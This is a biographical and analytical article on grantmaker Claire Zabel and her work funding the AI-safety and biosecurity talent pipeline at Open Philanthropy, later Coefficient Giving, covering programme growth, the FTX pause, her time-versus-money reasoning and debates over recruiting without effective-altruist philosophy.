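# Claire Zabel on funding the growth of the AI safety talent pipeline

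## Claire Zabel's career and the programme she ran

Claire Zabel is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Between 2018 and 2024 she ran its programme that funds courses, fellowships, student groups, scholarships and career advice to bring people into work on the dangers of advanced AI and engineered pandemics. She now leads another team there that plans for the possibility that very powerful AI arrives within a few years.

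Open Philanthropy researched where charitable money would do the most good and recommended grants to donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It began as a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put its age at seven, ten or thirteen years, depending on how one counts. According to Coefficient Giving's 2026 hiring notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the organisation has directed over $5 billion since 2014 to causes ranging from malaria to farm animal welfare.

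Zabel's part of this work uses terms from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, which leads them to focus on existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Global catastrophic risks are a broader category, covering any danger that could do severe harm worldwide. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Rose and Bergal, two former members of Zabel's team, thought this might happen in the following decades.

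Direct work is research, policy or other work on these problems themselves. Capacity building, or field-building, is funding that increases the number and ability of people doing direct work. A typical example is a grant to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The money pays advisers who talk to interested people about their careers, and the grant succeeds if some of those people take useful jobs they otherwise would not have.

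### Stanford, GiveWell and biosecurity

Zabel took bachelor's and master's degrees in Earth Systems at Stanford University, where she researched the science, ethics and governance of solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. According to Coefficient Giving's staff page, *Claire Zabel*, she was a research analyst at GiveWell before joining the organisation. An older profile, from when it was called Open Philanthropy, gives August 2015 as the date she joined, also as a research analyst. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had not yet fully separated, so the two jobs may not have been clearly distinct.

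Her early public work was on biosecurity. In August 2017 she gave a talk, *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*, to an audience of effective altruists who she said had known about the subject for a while without digging into it as deeply as others. According to an AI-generated abstract in Pablo Stafforini's online catalogue, she treated deliberate attacks as a more likely source of global catastrophe than natural outbreaks or laboratory accidents, with gene editing adding to the danger.

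By the summer of 2018 she was a programme officer spending about half her time on biosecurity. In a talk that year at the Effective Altruism Global conference, Zabel (2018) described a small scheme that in retrospect seems similar to her later work. Open Philanthropy had offered to fund graduate study and internships for people who wanted to work on the worst biological risks, and had accepted six applicants. She was pleased with all six but unsure whether to run the scheme again. She did not know how much a lack of money was holding such people back, and she worried that applicants would read the funding as a strong endorsement of career routes that her team did not yet understand well.

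In the same talk, Zabel discussed a study of research on viral pathogens, which Stafforini's catalogue lists under her name as *Research and development to decrease biosecurity risks from viral pathogens*. She credited most of the work to two colleagues in scientific research, Heather Youngs and Chris Somerville. They had found no hard scientific barrier to making effective vaccines very quickly, though she expected that there might be some, along with many logistical barriers. They also thought antiviral drugs were comparatively neglected. Zabel gave antivirals as an example of where effective altruists might find a niche in a field with far more money and staff than AI safety had. She said such measures attract little interest because they are of little use from day to day, but would matter a great deal in an extreme emergency.

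She spent much of her time on secrecy. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a description of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The "unilateralist's curse", a concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes such hazards worse. If many well-meaning people can each publish something harmful, only one of them has to misjudge the danger for the harm to occur. In an example from her own work, Zabel wanted to share a document with someone she considered smart and a potential ally. She thought the risk was minimal, but she held the document back because an adviser she respected disagreed. She did not recommend maximum caution as a general rule, however, because too much caution makes recruitment very hard and leaves newcomers unable to judge what to work on.

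According to her staff page, Zabel oversaw the biosecurity team in 2018–2019 and again in 2023–2024. When someone in the 2018 audience asked how established biosecurity experts had received Open Philanthropy, she referred the question to a colleague who specialised in the field and had done far more of the grantmaking than she had.

### The capacity-building programme

Sources differ slightly on when Zabel took charge of capacity building. Coefficient Giving dates her leadership from 2018. Zabel wrote in a March 2022 update on the team's work that she took over in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had been handling the area part-time. A gradual handover would explain both dates, but neither source describes one.

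Zabel inherited a modest programme that grew quickly. By her figures, it committed about $17 million in 2019, about $26 million in 2020, about $60 million in 2021 and more than $65 million in the first months of 2022. Some of the 2022 grants were not yet final, and a few unusually large ones accounted for part of the increase. Bastian Stern and Eli Rose began working with her in 2020, and Asya Bergal joined in 2021, bringing the team to four. Zabel said that two of her main mistakes were not hiring sooner and tending to spread herself and her team across too many projects.

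She was also wary of the totals. She estimated that the best tenth of the team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, even among grants that all deserved funding. The total therefore measures the programme's size, but is a poor guide to its impact unless one knows which grants make it up. She reported the figures because they were easy to report and she thought they roughly tracked the growth in projects worth supporting. For comparison, Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that Open Philanthropy as a whole recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022. He singled out the longtermist teams' use of open calls, which had turned up hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects.

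The programme has had several names. In 2022 Zabel called her group the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team, while Open Philanthropy listed the grants under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". It later became Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which dropped both effective altruism and longtermism from the name, and Open Philanthropy now described its aim as increasing the number of people trying to prevent catastrophic events. By the time its web page no longer listed Zabel among the staff, the programme had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million. The team kept its name when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. The funder now also has a fund called Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, for work that cuts across AI and biosecurity or falls outside both.

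Eli Rose succeeded Zabel, and Coefficient Giving's page on him gives his title as programme director. A more recent page, on Ben Esche, lists Esche as interim programme director, so the leadership may have changed again. According to the funder's page on George Rosenfeld, the team is under Rosenfeld, the deputy director for global catastrophic risks, who also oversees technical AI safety. Writing in a personal capacity in 2026, Asya Bergal reported that the team had 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmakers, and had given away more than $150 million in 2025. That is roughly $14 million per staff member, close to the 2021 ratio. The team's largest grantees include MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors; BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses; and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley.

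### The collapse of FTX

The programme grew fastest while a second large donor was entering the same field. The principals of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had set up the FTX Foundation, whose Future Fund quickly became a major source of money for longtermist projects. FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid what turned out to be a vast fraud. Organisations lost money the Future Fund had promised them, and some that had already received grants wondered whether they would have to return them.

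Open Philanthropy held no investments in FTX, but it was now the obvious place for stranded projects to seek money. Within days, Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced that it would pause most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how far to raise its funding bar, the expected impact per dollar required for a grant. The pause covered AI risk, biosecurity and Zabel's area, community growth. Urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear a higher bar could still go ahead, and Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments. Besides FTX, Karnofsky also cited the fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, which had shrunk the available capital, and the growing number of projects seeking money as reasons for raising the bar.

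On 16 November Stern, from Zabel's team, posted a call for applications from affected grantees, one of several offers of help collected on the EA Forum. Grantees could apply if they had never received money the Future Fund had committed to them, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. Open Philanthropy promised quick answers in urgent cases and said it would take the value of stability into account. Staff would judge each application by the same standard as any other longtermist proposal. They did not promise to replace the lost grants, and warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might fail. They also did not expect to offer a programme to insure grantees against clawbacks, which are legal demands to return money already paid out.

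Open Philanthropy ended the pause around the turn of the year, about a month before Karnofsky (2023) announced this on 30 January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. To set the new bar, it ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, and some made by FTX-linked funders. It then sorted them into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with what it could afford to spend every year for the next 20 to 50 years. Grants in the top four tiers would qualify, and those in the fifth would qualify under certain conditions. Between 40% and 70% of the money granted over those 18 months would have met this bar, and Karnofsky's best single estimate was 55%. He added that the remaining grants had not been bad ones. He published no separate figure for capacity building, so the effect on Zabel's programme is unknown.

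Her part in these decisions is hard to establish. The head of each team ranked that team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the rankings, mostly deferring to the team heads' judgement. Zabel headed the capacity-building team, so she very probably ranked its grants, but Karnofsky does not name the people involved. Karnofsky himself announced the pause and issued the new guidance to grantmakers.

### Short timelines and the expansion of 2026

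In 2025 Zabel started the Short Timelines Special Projects team, which she still leads. "Timelines" are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Coefficient Giving's other AI teams each cover a theme, such as policy or technical safety research, and choose work that makes sense across a range of possible arrival dates. Zabel's team looks for work that would be worth doing if transformative AI is only a few years away, and takes on projects that the other teams do not sufficiently cover.

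The team does much more than decide on grants. In the 2026 hiring notice, Coefficient Giving described its mission, in effect, as making sure that no useful way of spending money goes untried if transformative AI comes soon. Staff might write a proposal for an organisation that does not yet exist, look for someone to found it, and then fund it. They also research strategy, recruit for important posts at other organisations and bring together senior people who work on related problems. When a charity is unsuitable, they may invest in or work with a company. The team wanted recruits with a broad understanding of AI strategy who were willing to move between subjects, and preferred them to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Zabel's colleagues on the team include Max Daniel, a senior programme officer who previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Moritz von Knebel, who became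 chief of staff in May 2026.

Her team is one part of a much larger expansion. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and had committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. It said it was moving quickly mainly because many experts now expected transformative AI sooner than before, and because new donors seemed likely to enter the field, which would need organisations able to use their money well. In November, Reid (2026) made much the same argument about new donors in favour of giving faster to global health, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments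 to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

The funder has also changed how it approves grants. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman was setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

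Alongside these figures the funder launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people, especially staff of the leading AI companies, to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Ryan Fugate led the project, though starting new organisations is also a large part of what Zabel's team does. The September announcement credits Zabel with launching the short-timelines team, and credits her and two colleagues with working on these problems for many years before they drew wide attention. It also says that a shortage of staff to make the grants was still holding back the expansion.

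## People as the scarce resource, and the grants that followed

Zabel had built her strategy around a shortage of people four years before the 2026 expansion ran short of grantmakers. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, published on 10 March, Zabel (2022) explained why her team was spending less time judging grants and more time creating things to fund. She wrote as a member of staff but said the post mostly represented her own perspective.

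Zabel's argument starts from her experience that most projects doing direct work on longtermist priorities lacked people who shared their aims and suited the job. The same month, Open Philanthropy advertised jobs on her team in a notice that described a "funding overhang", meaning donors had more money available than good projects could use. The notice cited estimates that only 2,000 to 3,000 people worldwide were significantly engaged with effective altruism.

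Neither document gives the number of vacancies, but Zabel thought it had become much easier to get a job at an effective altruist organisation, and that employers now competed for the most promising candidates. Yet there were still many more applicants than jobs. The shortage she had in mind was therefore of particular kinds of people, which can exist even when many applicants are rejected.

Meanwhile, Zabel cited Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours on the vast rise in funding from effective altruists, and she suspected from talking to other donors that more donors would come forward if they saw clearer gaps to fill. She had also come to trust the grants her team was already making. She said a funder is likely to learn much less from its fifth evaluation of an organisation than from its first, and her team's research suggested that past grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate.

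From this she concluded that most future grants of the same kind would clear the funding bar comfortably, so further checking would seldom change a decision. She thought grantmakers would do more good by designing new schemes or doing research that helped people find useful work. She added that grantmakers are drawn to borderline cases because those are the hardest to decide, even though approving or rejecting a grant close to the bar has nearly the same expected result. Zabel acknowledged that a longer look can reveal a grant to be excellent or harmful, but thought this was rare. Her case for evaluating less depends heavily on that judgement, since a few very harmful grants could outweigh the benefit of many hours saved.

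Zabel did not conclude that everyone should become a recruiter, because good direct work also attracts people. One new idea can lead to several smaller research questions, and a new organisation creates jobs for people who would not found one themselves. She thought many community builders underestimated how much they needed to understand the problems they were recruiting for. When a commenter asked about programmes that train community builders, she supported experiments but was unsure whether the field had already gone too far in that direction.

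### Dollars per career change and hours per career change

The update's main practical proposal was to judge many grants by time-effectiveness, the impact per hour of scarce, committed people's labour, instead of impact per dollar. Zabel explained it by comparing two ways of getting someone into a more useful career. When her team funds 80,000 Hours, each career change takes a moderate amount of money, a little of her team's time and a lot of an adviser's time. A scholarship takes much more money and a moderate amount of her team's time but none of an adviser's, so each career change takes fewer hours overall.

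Zabel gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a career change costs $20,000 and 40 hours of committed people's time through advising, or $150,000 and 10 hours through a scholarship. Advising then achieves seven and a half times as much per dollar, while the scholarship achieves four times as much per hour. Which is better overall depends on the value of an hour. If an hour is worth *w* dollars, the full costs are:

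- Advising: 20,000 + 40*w*
- Scholarship: 150,000 + 10*w*

The scholarship saves 30 hours but costs $130,000 more, so it is cheaper overall only when an hour is worth more than about $4,333. At $1,000 an hour, advising costs $60,000 and the scholarship $160,000. At $10,000 an hour, advising costs $420,000 and the scholarship $250,000. These figures hold only if both methods cause the change. If half the scholarship holders would have chosen the same career anyway, each change caused by the scholarships would cost twice as much.

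Zabel said she would ideally have an exchange rate between hours and dollars that she trusted. Without one, she used time-effectiveness as a rule of thumb for whether time or money would usually matter more. She was uneasy about how people might apply it. Most important projects would need a lot of committed people's time whatever she did, and she worried that newcomers were already too hesitant to ask for help.

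The comparison confused some readers. Ben Pace, a commenter, took her to mean that the scholarships did too little per dollar to justify funding and became worthwhile only once time was counted. Zabel disagreed. She thought at least many of the scholarships met the ordinary funding bar, even though they did less per dollar on average than career advising, because 80,000 Hours could not use unlimited money well. If its advising could use vastly more money just as effectively, she could imagine funding the scholarships only for the time they saved.

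So the new measure changed fewer funding decisions than it might seem to. Zabel expected it to matter more to individuals choosing what to do. For example, someone could mentor a few promising people for a low salary or spend heavily on advertising a good piece of writing. She thought the advertising might currently be the better choice, since it might achieve more with the same hours. For similar reasons, she wanted to fund more marketing of existing material, because few people understand the subject deeply enough to write something original, whereas money and marketing skill can spread what already exists.

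### The schemes

Zabel named four open calls as examples of the new approach: early-career funding, undergraduate scholarships, course development grants and a request for outreach proposals. All four were running before she published the update, so she was partly explaining a change that had already begun. The Century Fellowship, a more generous scheme for individuals, followed in 2022.

The early-career funding is the oldest of the five and the only one still open under its own rules. According to Open Philanthropy's *Updates to Open Phil’s career development and transition*, it began in 2020, mainly to pay for graduate study. Open Philanthropy aimed it at people early in their careers who wanted to improve the long-term future and did not qualify for its separate biosecurity scheme. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* records about $1.8 million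 in awards in February 2021, to be spent over two years. A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.8 million on similar terms.

The scheme later became "career development and transition funding", absorbed the biosecurity scholarship and explicitly opened to older applicants. A professor could apply for funding to spend a year's sabbatical exploring AI safety, or a former machine-learning engineer for six months of independent study. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was still taking applications and had begun a period of several weeks in which it assessed them jointly with BlueDot Impact, though it kept the final decision.

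The undergraduate scholarships were for students with exceptional academic records who wanted to use their careers to do good. They had to be applying to a leading American or British university where they would not count as domestic students. Coefficient Giving's *Undergraduate Scholarships* explains that such students have far fewer sources of aid, and that some American universities consider whether foreign applicants can pay when deciding whom to admit. The funder generally did not offer scholarships for Harvard, MIT and five other institutions that admit students regardless of financial need and then meet that need in full, because its money would make less difference there.

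The first round appears to have been for students starting in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Undergraduate Scholarships 2022* puts that year's funding at about $2.2 million, a figure revised in August 2024 that could still change with tuition and exchange rates. In the second round, whose main deadline was in August 2022, the funder offered seven scholarships. By the third, for students starting in 2024, it had significantly raised its funding bar for the scheme and expected to make two to six offers. It then closed the scheme permanently.

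The Century Fellowship gave people who were starting a career or had recently changed direction at least $100,000 a year for two years. Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship* also lists $10,000 a year for personal development, health insurance money for fellows in the United States, and seed funding that could pay for up to five full-time collaborators. Anyone could apply. Staff mainly judged the person, because they expected fellows' plans to change a great deal. Grant records show about $1 million for the 2022 cohort.

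Applications closed in September 2023. The funder said its reasons were mostly specific to the fellowship and had little to do with the recent fall in funding. It had come to think that shorter grants, or grants tied to particular activities, were better in almost all cases, so running a separate fellowship was an inefficient use of staff time. Saving staff time had also been one of Zabel's reasons for creating schemes like this.

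Course development grants paid academics to create university courses on subjects such as AI alignment, catastrophic biological risks, effective altruism and longtermism. The scheme had started by October 2021, when the philosopher Jake Nebel's university received $33,000 for a course on longtermism, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California*. Academics in any country could apply. A typical mid-career grant was $30,000 to $50,000, mostly to cover summer salary or release from other teaching. Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah* records a later grant of $31,773 for Daniel Brown's course on human-AI alignment.

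This was a cheap way to reach students, because the university already had the students and paid the teacher. The funder hoped grantees would teach each course at least three times but did not require it. Coefficient Giving lists 17 academics or teaching teams who received grants, and says the scheme is closed for the foreseeable future.

*Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (Bergal and Zabel, 2021), issued that July, was the broadest request. It covered camps, fellowships and workshops for promising people aged 15 to 25, and books, videos, podcasts and other material to spread relevant ideas widely. The first application was short. Open Philanthropy would pay some applicants to develop an idea full-time for three months, and would also consider projects needing millions of dollars a year. Bergal and Zabel warned that programmes for young people could do harm by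 putting them in environments where they had bad experiences, and that careless publicity could alienate people who might otherwise be sympathetic.

A year later, Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, reported the results. Of 94 applications, about 24 had no apparent connection to effective altruism or longtermism. The team funded 25 of the other 70, rejected 28 and referred 15 to other funders; one was still under evaluation and one applicant had apparently withdrawn. It had granted more than $5 million, an average of at least $200,000 per funded project. The funded projects included *Asterisk*, a new magazine; an essay contest on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*; a summer programme for competitive debaters; and translations into Portuguese and Japanese.

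Rose said that the number and quality of applications, not money, limited the scheme. This fits Zabel's diagnosis, although 70 relevant applications in a year may also mean that few people outside the movement had heard of the offer. Two newer calls have replaced the request. One covers work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI, and the other, described in Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism*, covers a wider range of subjects. *Open call*, a notice from the University of California, Santa Cruz to its researchers, listed the AI call as still open in March 2026, with average grants of around $300,000.

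These schemes illustrate Zabel's argument well, but they accounted for a small part of her team's spending. The awards described here total roughly $15 million up to the summer of 2022, while the team committed more than $125 million between the start of 2021 and March 2022. Much of the rest went to organisations that depend on the kind of labour she considered scarce.

### When money became scarcer

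The value of an hour in the worked example depends on how much money is available. Money was plentiful in 2021, and Zabel's team did more than open new schemes. In a later comment, Zabel said that her team had been experimenting with approving requests by default if they were ready to go, matched its main priorities and did not need enormous sums. It also wanted to give some influence over funding to experienced people outside the team who had different ideas for spending the money.

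Zabel wrote the comment to explain a grant, committed in November 2021, towards the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. Part of her reasoning was that event staff lose hours whenever they have to learn a new building's layout and suppliers. By then, available funding had fallen hugely, and she did not know whether her team would make the same grant again. She thought it might still fund some similar projects, but only after working out the cost and the plans for using the building in more detail, since having less money made more evaluation worthwhile.

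### Mistakes made and mistakes feared

In 2022, by contrast, Zabel mostly regretted having been too cautious. She thought she had been slow to value time over money, had spent too long asking grantees for too much information, and should have argued harder for promising grants with little evidence behind them. She traced some of this to fear of embarrassment and of painful outcomes, such as a risky grant going badly or a new employee not working out. She also wished she had hired faster by accepting less certainty about each candidate and being more willing to part ways with hires who did not fit.

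A reader involved in hiring at several organisations asked whether others should do the same. Zabel replied that her team had been unusually cautious, and that she often gave inexperienced founders the opposite advice. She said many of them assumed a task would get done properly once it was somebody's job, and would give a hard research question to a new employee without a plan to train them or evidence that they were unusually talented. She thought faster hiring made more sense when the work was well defined, easy to check and teachable, and the manager was experienced and prepared to dismiss someone. She also thought individuals differed enormously in what they could do, which helps explain why she could see a shortage of people in a field full of applicants.

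She also listed mistakes she feared making in future, including measurability bias, which is a preference for grants that come with impressive numbers or famous names. On reflection, she slightly favoured helping a few exceptionally promising people think through the questions holding them back, although this produces less to report. She expected this risk of bias to increase as her team grew, because she would have to rely more on metrics and trust in colleagues and less on her own knowledge of each project.

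Her other main fear was motivated reasoning. She noticed herself flinching from the view, held by people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that transformative AI would very probably be catastrophic and that most or all research on preventing this had little hope. Much of the argument made sense to her, but it frightened her and implied that people in her position could do less good. She also said she would become much more pessimistic about the value of her team's work if the community showed no early signs of faster growth within a year or two, despite all the new recruitment projects.

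Miranda Zhang, a commenter, raised the related worry that grantmakers would come to judge applicants by name and reputation. The community is small, and when a funder wants people who share its aims, relying on reputation is easier than investigating a stranger. Zhang had read the update after Zabel's talk at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Conference, and described it as a more detailed account of Zabel's recent changes of mind. Zabel agreed that such risks needed close watching, but proposed no safeguard. Her own strategy arguably increases the risk Zhang raised, because a funder that spends less time on evaluation has to rely more on what it already knows about people.

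Another reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would fund critics of effective altruism and longtermism. Zabel said she would be delighted to, but would judge candidates partly on whether they understood these ideas deeply and accepted the goal of doing as much good as possible. Many well-informed critics would qualify, but those who reject that goal would start at a disadvantage.

### Founders and grantmakers

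More recently, Zabel's colleagues have described shortages of narrower groups of people. By March 2025, Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work in that area for a year or two. He attributed the shortage partly to difficulty hiring people with technical knowledge. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

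In late 2025 the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team said that most activities that might improve the outcome of transformative AI had no significant project behind them. Examples included tools to verify compliance with international AI treaties and better systems for reporting AI incidents. This was mainly because funders received no promising applications, which the team head blamed on a lack of founders. The proposed remedy was "active grantmaking", in which funders look for founders themselves, as Zabel's short-timelines team also does. This takes much more staff time than answering applications, so a shortage of founders worsens the shortage of grantmakers.

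In a May 2026 appeal for applicants, a team leader at Coefficient Giving estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the team leader wrote, the same money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

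One commenter found this hard to believe. The commenter said that organisations kept pleading for people and then turned away thousands of capable applicants, and that a colleague of the team leader had earlier suggested grantmakers needed about six years' experience. The commenter also named five established groups that could use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor, distributes millions with temporary staff who investigate for a month or two. If that method works, it is unclear why Coefficient Giving could not use it.

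The team leader replied that generalist posts often suited recent graduates, though a team can take on only so many before it needs more managers. The team leader also said that some good organisations still lacked money because they wanted a wider range of donors, because extra spending would fall below the funding bar, or because they were waiting for staff to have time to reassess them. Only the last reason reflects a shortage of grantmakers, so the reply partly supports the original claim. The better defence was that new recruits on that team would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which temporary staff answering applications could not easily do. Another commenter noted that the early-career hires the team leader had mentioned all went to Harvard or Oxford.

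## Recruiting through effective altruism or through the risks themselves

Zabel suspected that suitable people were scarce partly because of how her own movement recruited. Recruiters who worried most about AI and engineered pandemics usually began by explaining effective altruism or longtermism, and she thought this put off able people who might have cared about the dangers directly. Zabel (2023) made this argument in a July 2022 memo for retreat attendees and published it, lightly edited, the following June as *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world*. She drew on her experience running the capacity-building team but called the argument her own hypothesis, not an official position of Open Philanthropy. By publication, she held most of its conclusions more strongly.

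### Why the philosophy might be unnecessary

Zabel claimed that effective altruism and longtermism were no longer cruxes for working on existential risk, meaning that someone could reject both and still have reason to do this work. People who think AI or an engineered disease could soon kill everyone can want to prevent it to protect themselves, their families and everything they have worked for. They do not need a theory of impartial charity or a view about people living in the far future. She pointed out that many of the most popular stories are about saving the world, which suggests that the goal already fits ordinary morality.

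Vanessa, who works on technical AI safety and commented on the essay under her first name, was a good example. She had made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission, but she was not a longtermist, rejected utilitarianism and cared far more about the people around her than about strangers. She was also willing to recruit talented people who did not care about AI risk at all, if they found the mathematics interesting.

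It is less clear whether someone who wants to help all living people equally would have reason to prioritise existential risk without longtermism. Readers debated this under a later post, *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, which defends a similar position. One commenter cited a fairly optimistic calculation in which reducing existential risk saves a living person for about $9,000, enough to save about two people by preventing malaria. Another replied that even a programme as expensive as the Manhattan Project, about $26 billion in today's money, would do far better if it cut the risk by one percentage point, because it would save an expected 80 million of the world's 8 billion people at $325 each.

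The first comment implies that saving a life from malaria costs $4,500. At that rate, the $26 billion programme would be as cost-effective if it cut the risk by only about 0.07 percentage points, but there is little evidence about how much any programme would cut it. Zabel's argument can hold despite this uncertainty, because it concerns what moves people to act. Someone who fears for their children is unlikely to compare AI safety with malaria nets before acting.

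### Her case for a different message

Zabel most wanted to reach people who might nod along to effective altruism and then do something they found more exciting. She thought the usual introduction could strike them as too philosophical or utilitarian, or not suit their tastes. The term "longtermism" also sounds like a concern with sustainability and distant problems, which is misleading if the danger is close. She had seen only hints that the movement was missing such people, and gave no estimate of how many there were.

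She thought the older approach had made more sense ten years earlier, when the risks seemed more remote and people were more likely to need a philosophical reason to work on them. Since then AI had visibly improved, and more credible people had explained why it might be hard to control. COVID-19 had made it easier to take human-made pandemics seriously, and many respected institutions had handled it worse than people expected. In a note added for publication, she said that AI progress now seemed to matter more than all the other changes.

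Zabel was also uneasy about whether it was honest for her and her colleagues to introduce people to a broad set of ideas about doing good while fairly confident that they would end up working on a few particular risks. Some newcomers were disappointed because what had looked like an accessible way to be a good person was sometimes elitist and far removed from its origins. Recruiting separately might also be fairer to effective altruists working on global health or animal welfare. At least some of them felt that the focus on existential risk was hurting their reputations and taking over conferences they valued.

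She expected her readers to resist the change, partly because the old message had worked on them and people tend to assume that what convinced them will convince others. Many readers also had friends and employees who were attached to effective altruism, and some had gained status in the movement through their interest in philosophy, which might count for less under a plainer message.

To correct for this bias, Zabel used a reversal test, which asks whether people would choose an existing arrangement if they were starting afresh. She imagined most effective altruists waking up with no memory of their movement and then hearing the arguments that existential risks might be close. She doubted that they would decide to recruit others by teaching effective altruism and longtermism. Persuading someone of a demanding philosophy as well as the facts about the risks would seem needlessly complicated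 when the facts alone might be enough. The test is good at exposing habit, but it also removes relevant evidence, because people without those memories would not know how many useful recruits the philosophy had already attracted.

Zabel wanted more courses, videos, books, retreats, groups and personal conversations about existential risk, AI safety or the idea that this could be the most important century in history. She was unsure about building large new institutions, such as a separate online forum for existential risk, because these tend to become monopolies. She guessed that it would be good to try moving a medium-sized share of effort away from the older route for a few years, while keeping that route strong. She also thought "effective altruism" and "longtermism" were still useful terms for what they actually describe.

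### Objections from within the movement

Zabel conceded that a large fraction of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through effective altruism. She said the fraction was higher than she would have predicted, even given that recruiters had put most of their effort into effective altruism. Many others had come through the rationality community, a loosely connected group interested in reasoning more clearly. She also knew of relatively few people who had come to work full-time on AI or biosecurity because of the existential-risk message alone, though she said this seemed less true in 2023 than in 2022.

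The same evidence came up in the later discussion of longtermism, where a commenter believed that longtermist writing had significantly influenced most of the influential people in technical AI safety, and found it hard to explain Open Philanthropy's work on AI and biosecurity without it. The post's author agreed that such writing had motivated many people, but saw a 10% to 40% chance that it had also alienated a group of capable, less philosophical people.

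Ollie Base mostly agreed with Zabel but pushed back on some points, partly to encourage open disagreement with funders. Base imagined that effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped teaching their general principles and only told people that the best charities were extremely effective. That message might have raised plenty of money, but the movement might then have taken much longer to notice existential risk, which it found by asking a more general question. Settling on one message in 2023 could similarly delay the next such discovery.

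Zabel partly anticipated this concern. She doubted that new arguments would make powerful technology seem so unlikely to arrive soon that a strong focus on existential risk was no longer justified. That is a reason to expect the current priority to last, but it does not address the chance of missing another priority. Her promise to keep recruitment through effective altruism strong is a better answer, because the movement would still attract people who want to compare causes.

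Jelle Donders was more worried about the recruits themselves. Someone who joins to do the most good can switch causes if the evidence changes and existential risk no longer seems to be the best option, but someone who joins to prevent one danger has no such reason to switch. Donders also feared that a movement built around existential risk would become more dogmatic, because its members would understand the underlying arguments less well and spend less time comparing their cause with others.

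Zabel gave an example that supports Donders. If the welfare of digital minds turned out to matter more than preventing misaligned AI, and the two goals conflicted, recruits who cared only about existential risk would be less helpful than recruits who shared the values of effective altruism. She thought this possibility was worth watching for but did not outweigh the case for reaching more people. How much it matters probably depends on the job. A grantmaker who cannot change priorities could misdirect a great deal of money, while a security engineer can do useful work without ever comparing causes.

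Nick Laing doubted that fear of extinction would hold people's commitment. Laing argued that enduring movements, from religions to civil rights and socialism, have a rich philosophy behind them. In Laing's view, many people would agree that extinction is bad, but very few would devote their lives to preventing it without something deeper to sustain them. Laing admitted that this could be wrong and suggested that someone test it by starting a group against existential risk without drawing on effective altruists.

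Later evidence on the general public bears on Laing's doubt. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. This fits Laing's prediction about extinction but not the proposed remedy of a deeper philosophy, since more immediate dangers raised concern. However, Zabel was trying to recruit a small number of unusually capable people, who may respond differently.

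Other commenters responded to her point about honesty with the opposite concern. One, posting as JBentham, thought it could also be dishonest to persuade people with arguments that the recruiters did not find the most compelling. JBentham thought recruiters could do this well by being open about their own views while explaining that other people might have different reasons to care.

Arepo, another pseudonymous commenter, argued that telling people that they and everyone they love might die suggests a concern with any disaster on that scale. But in practice, Arepo said, the movement concentrated on AI and the very deadliest pandemics, and paid little attention to nuclear war or other events that might kill 90% of humanity. Arepo wanted recruiters either to take those disasters more seriously or to be explicit about which causes they favoured.

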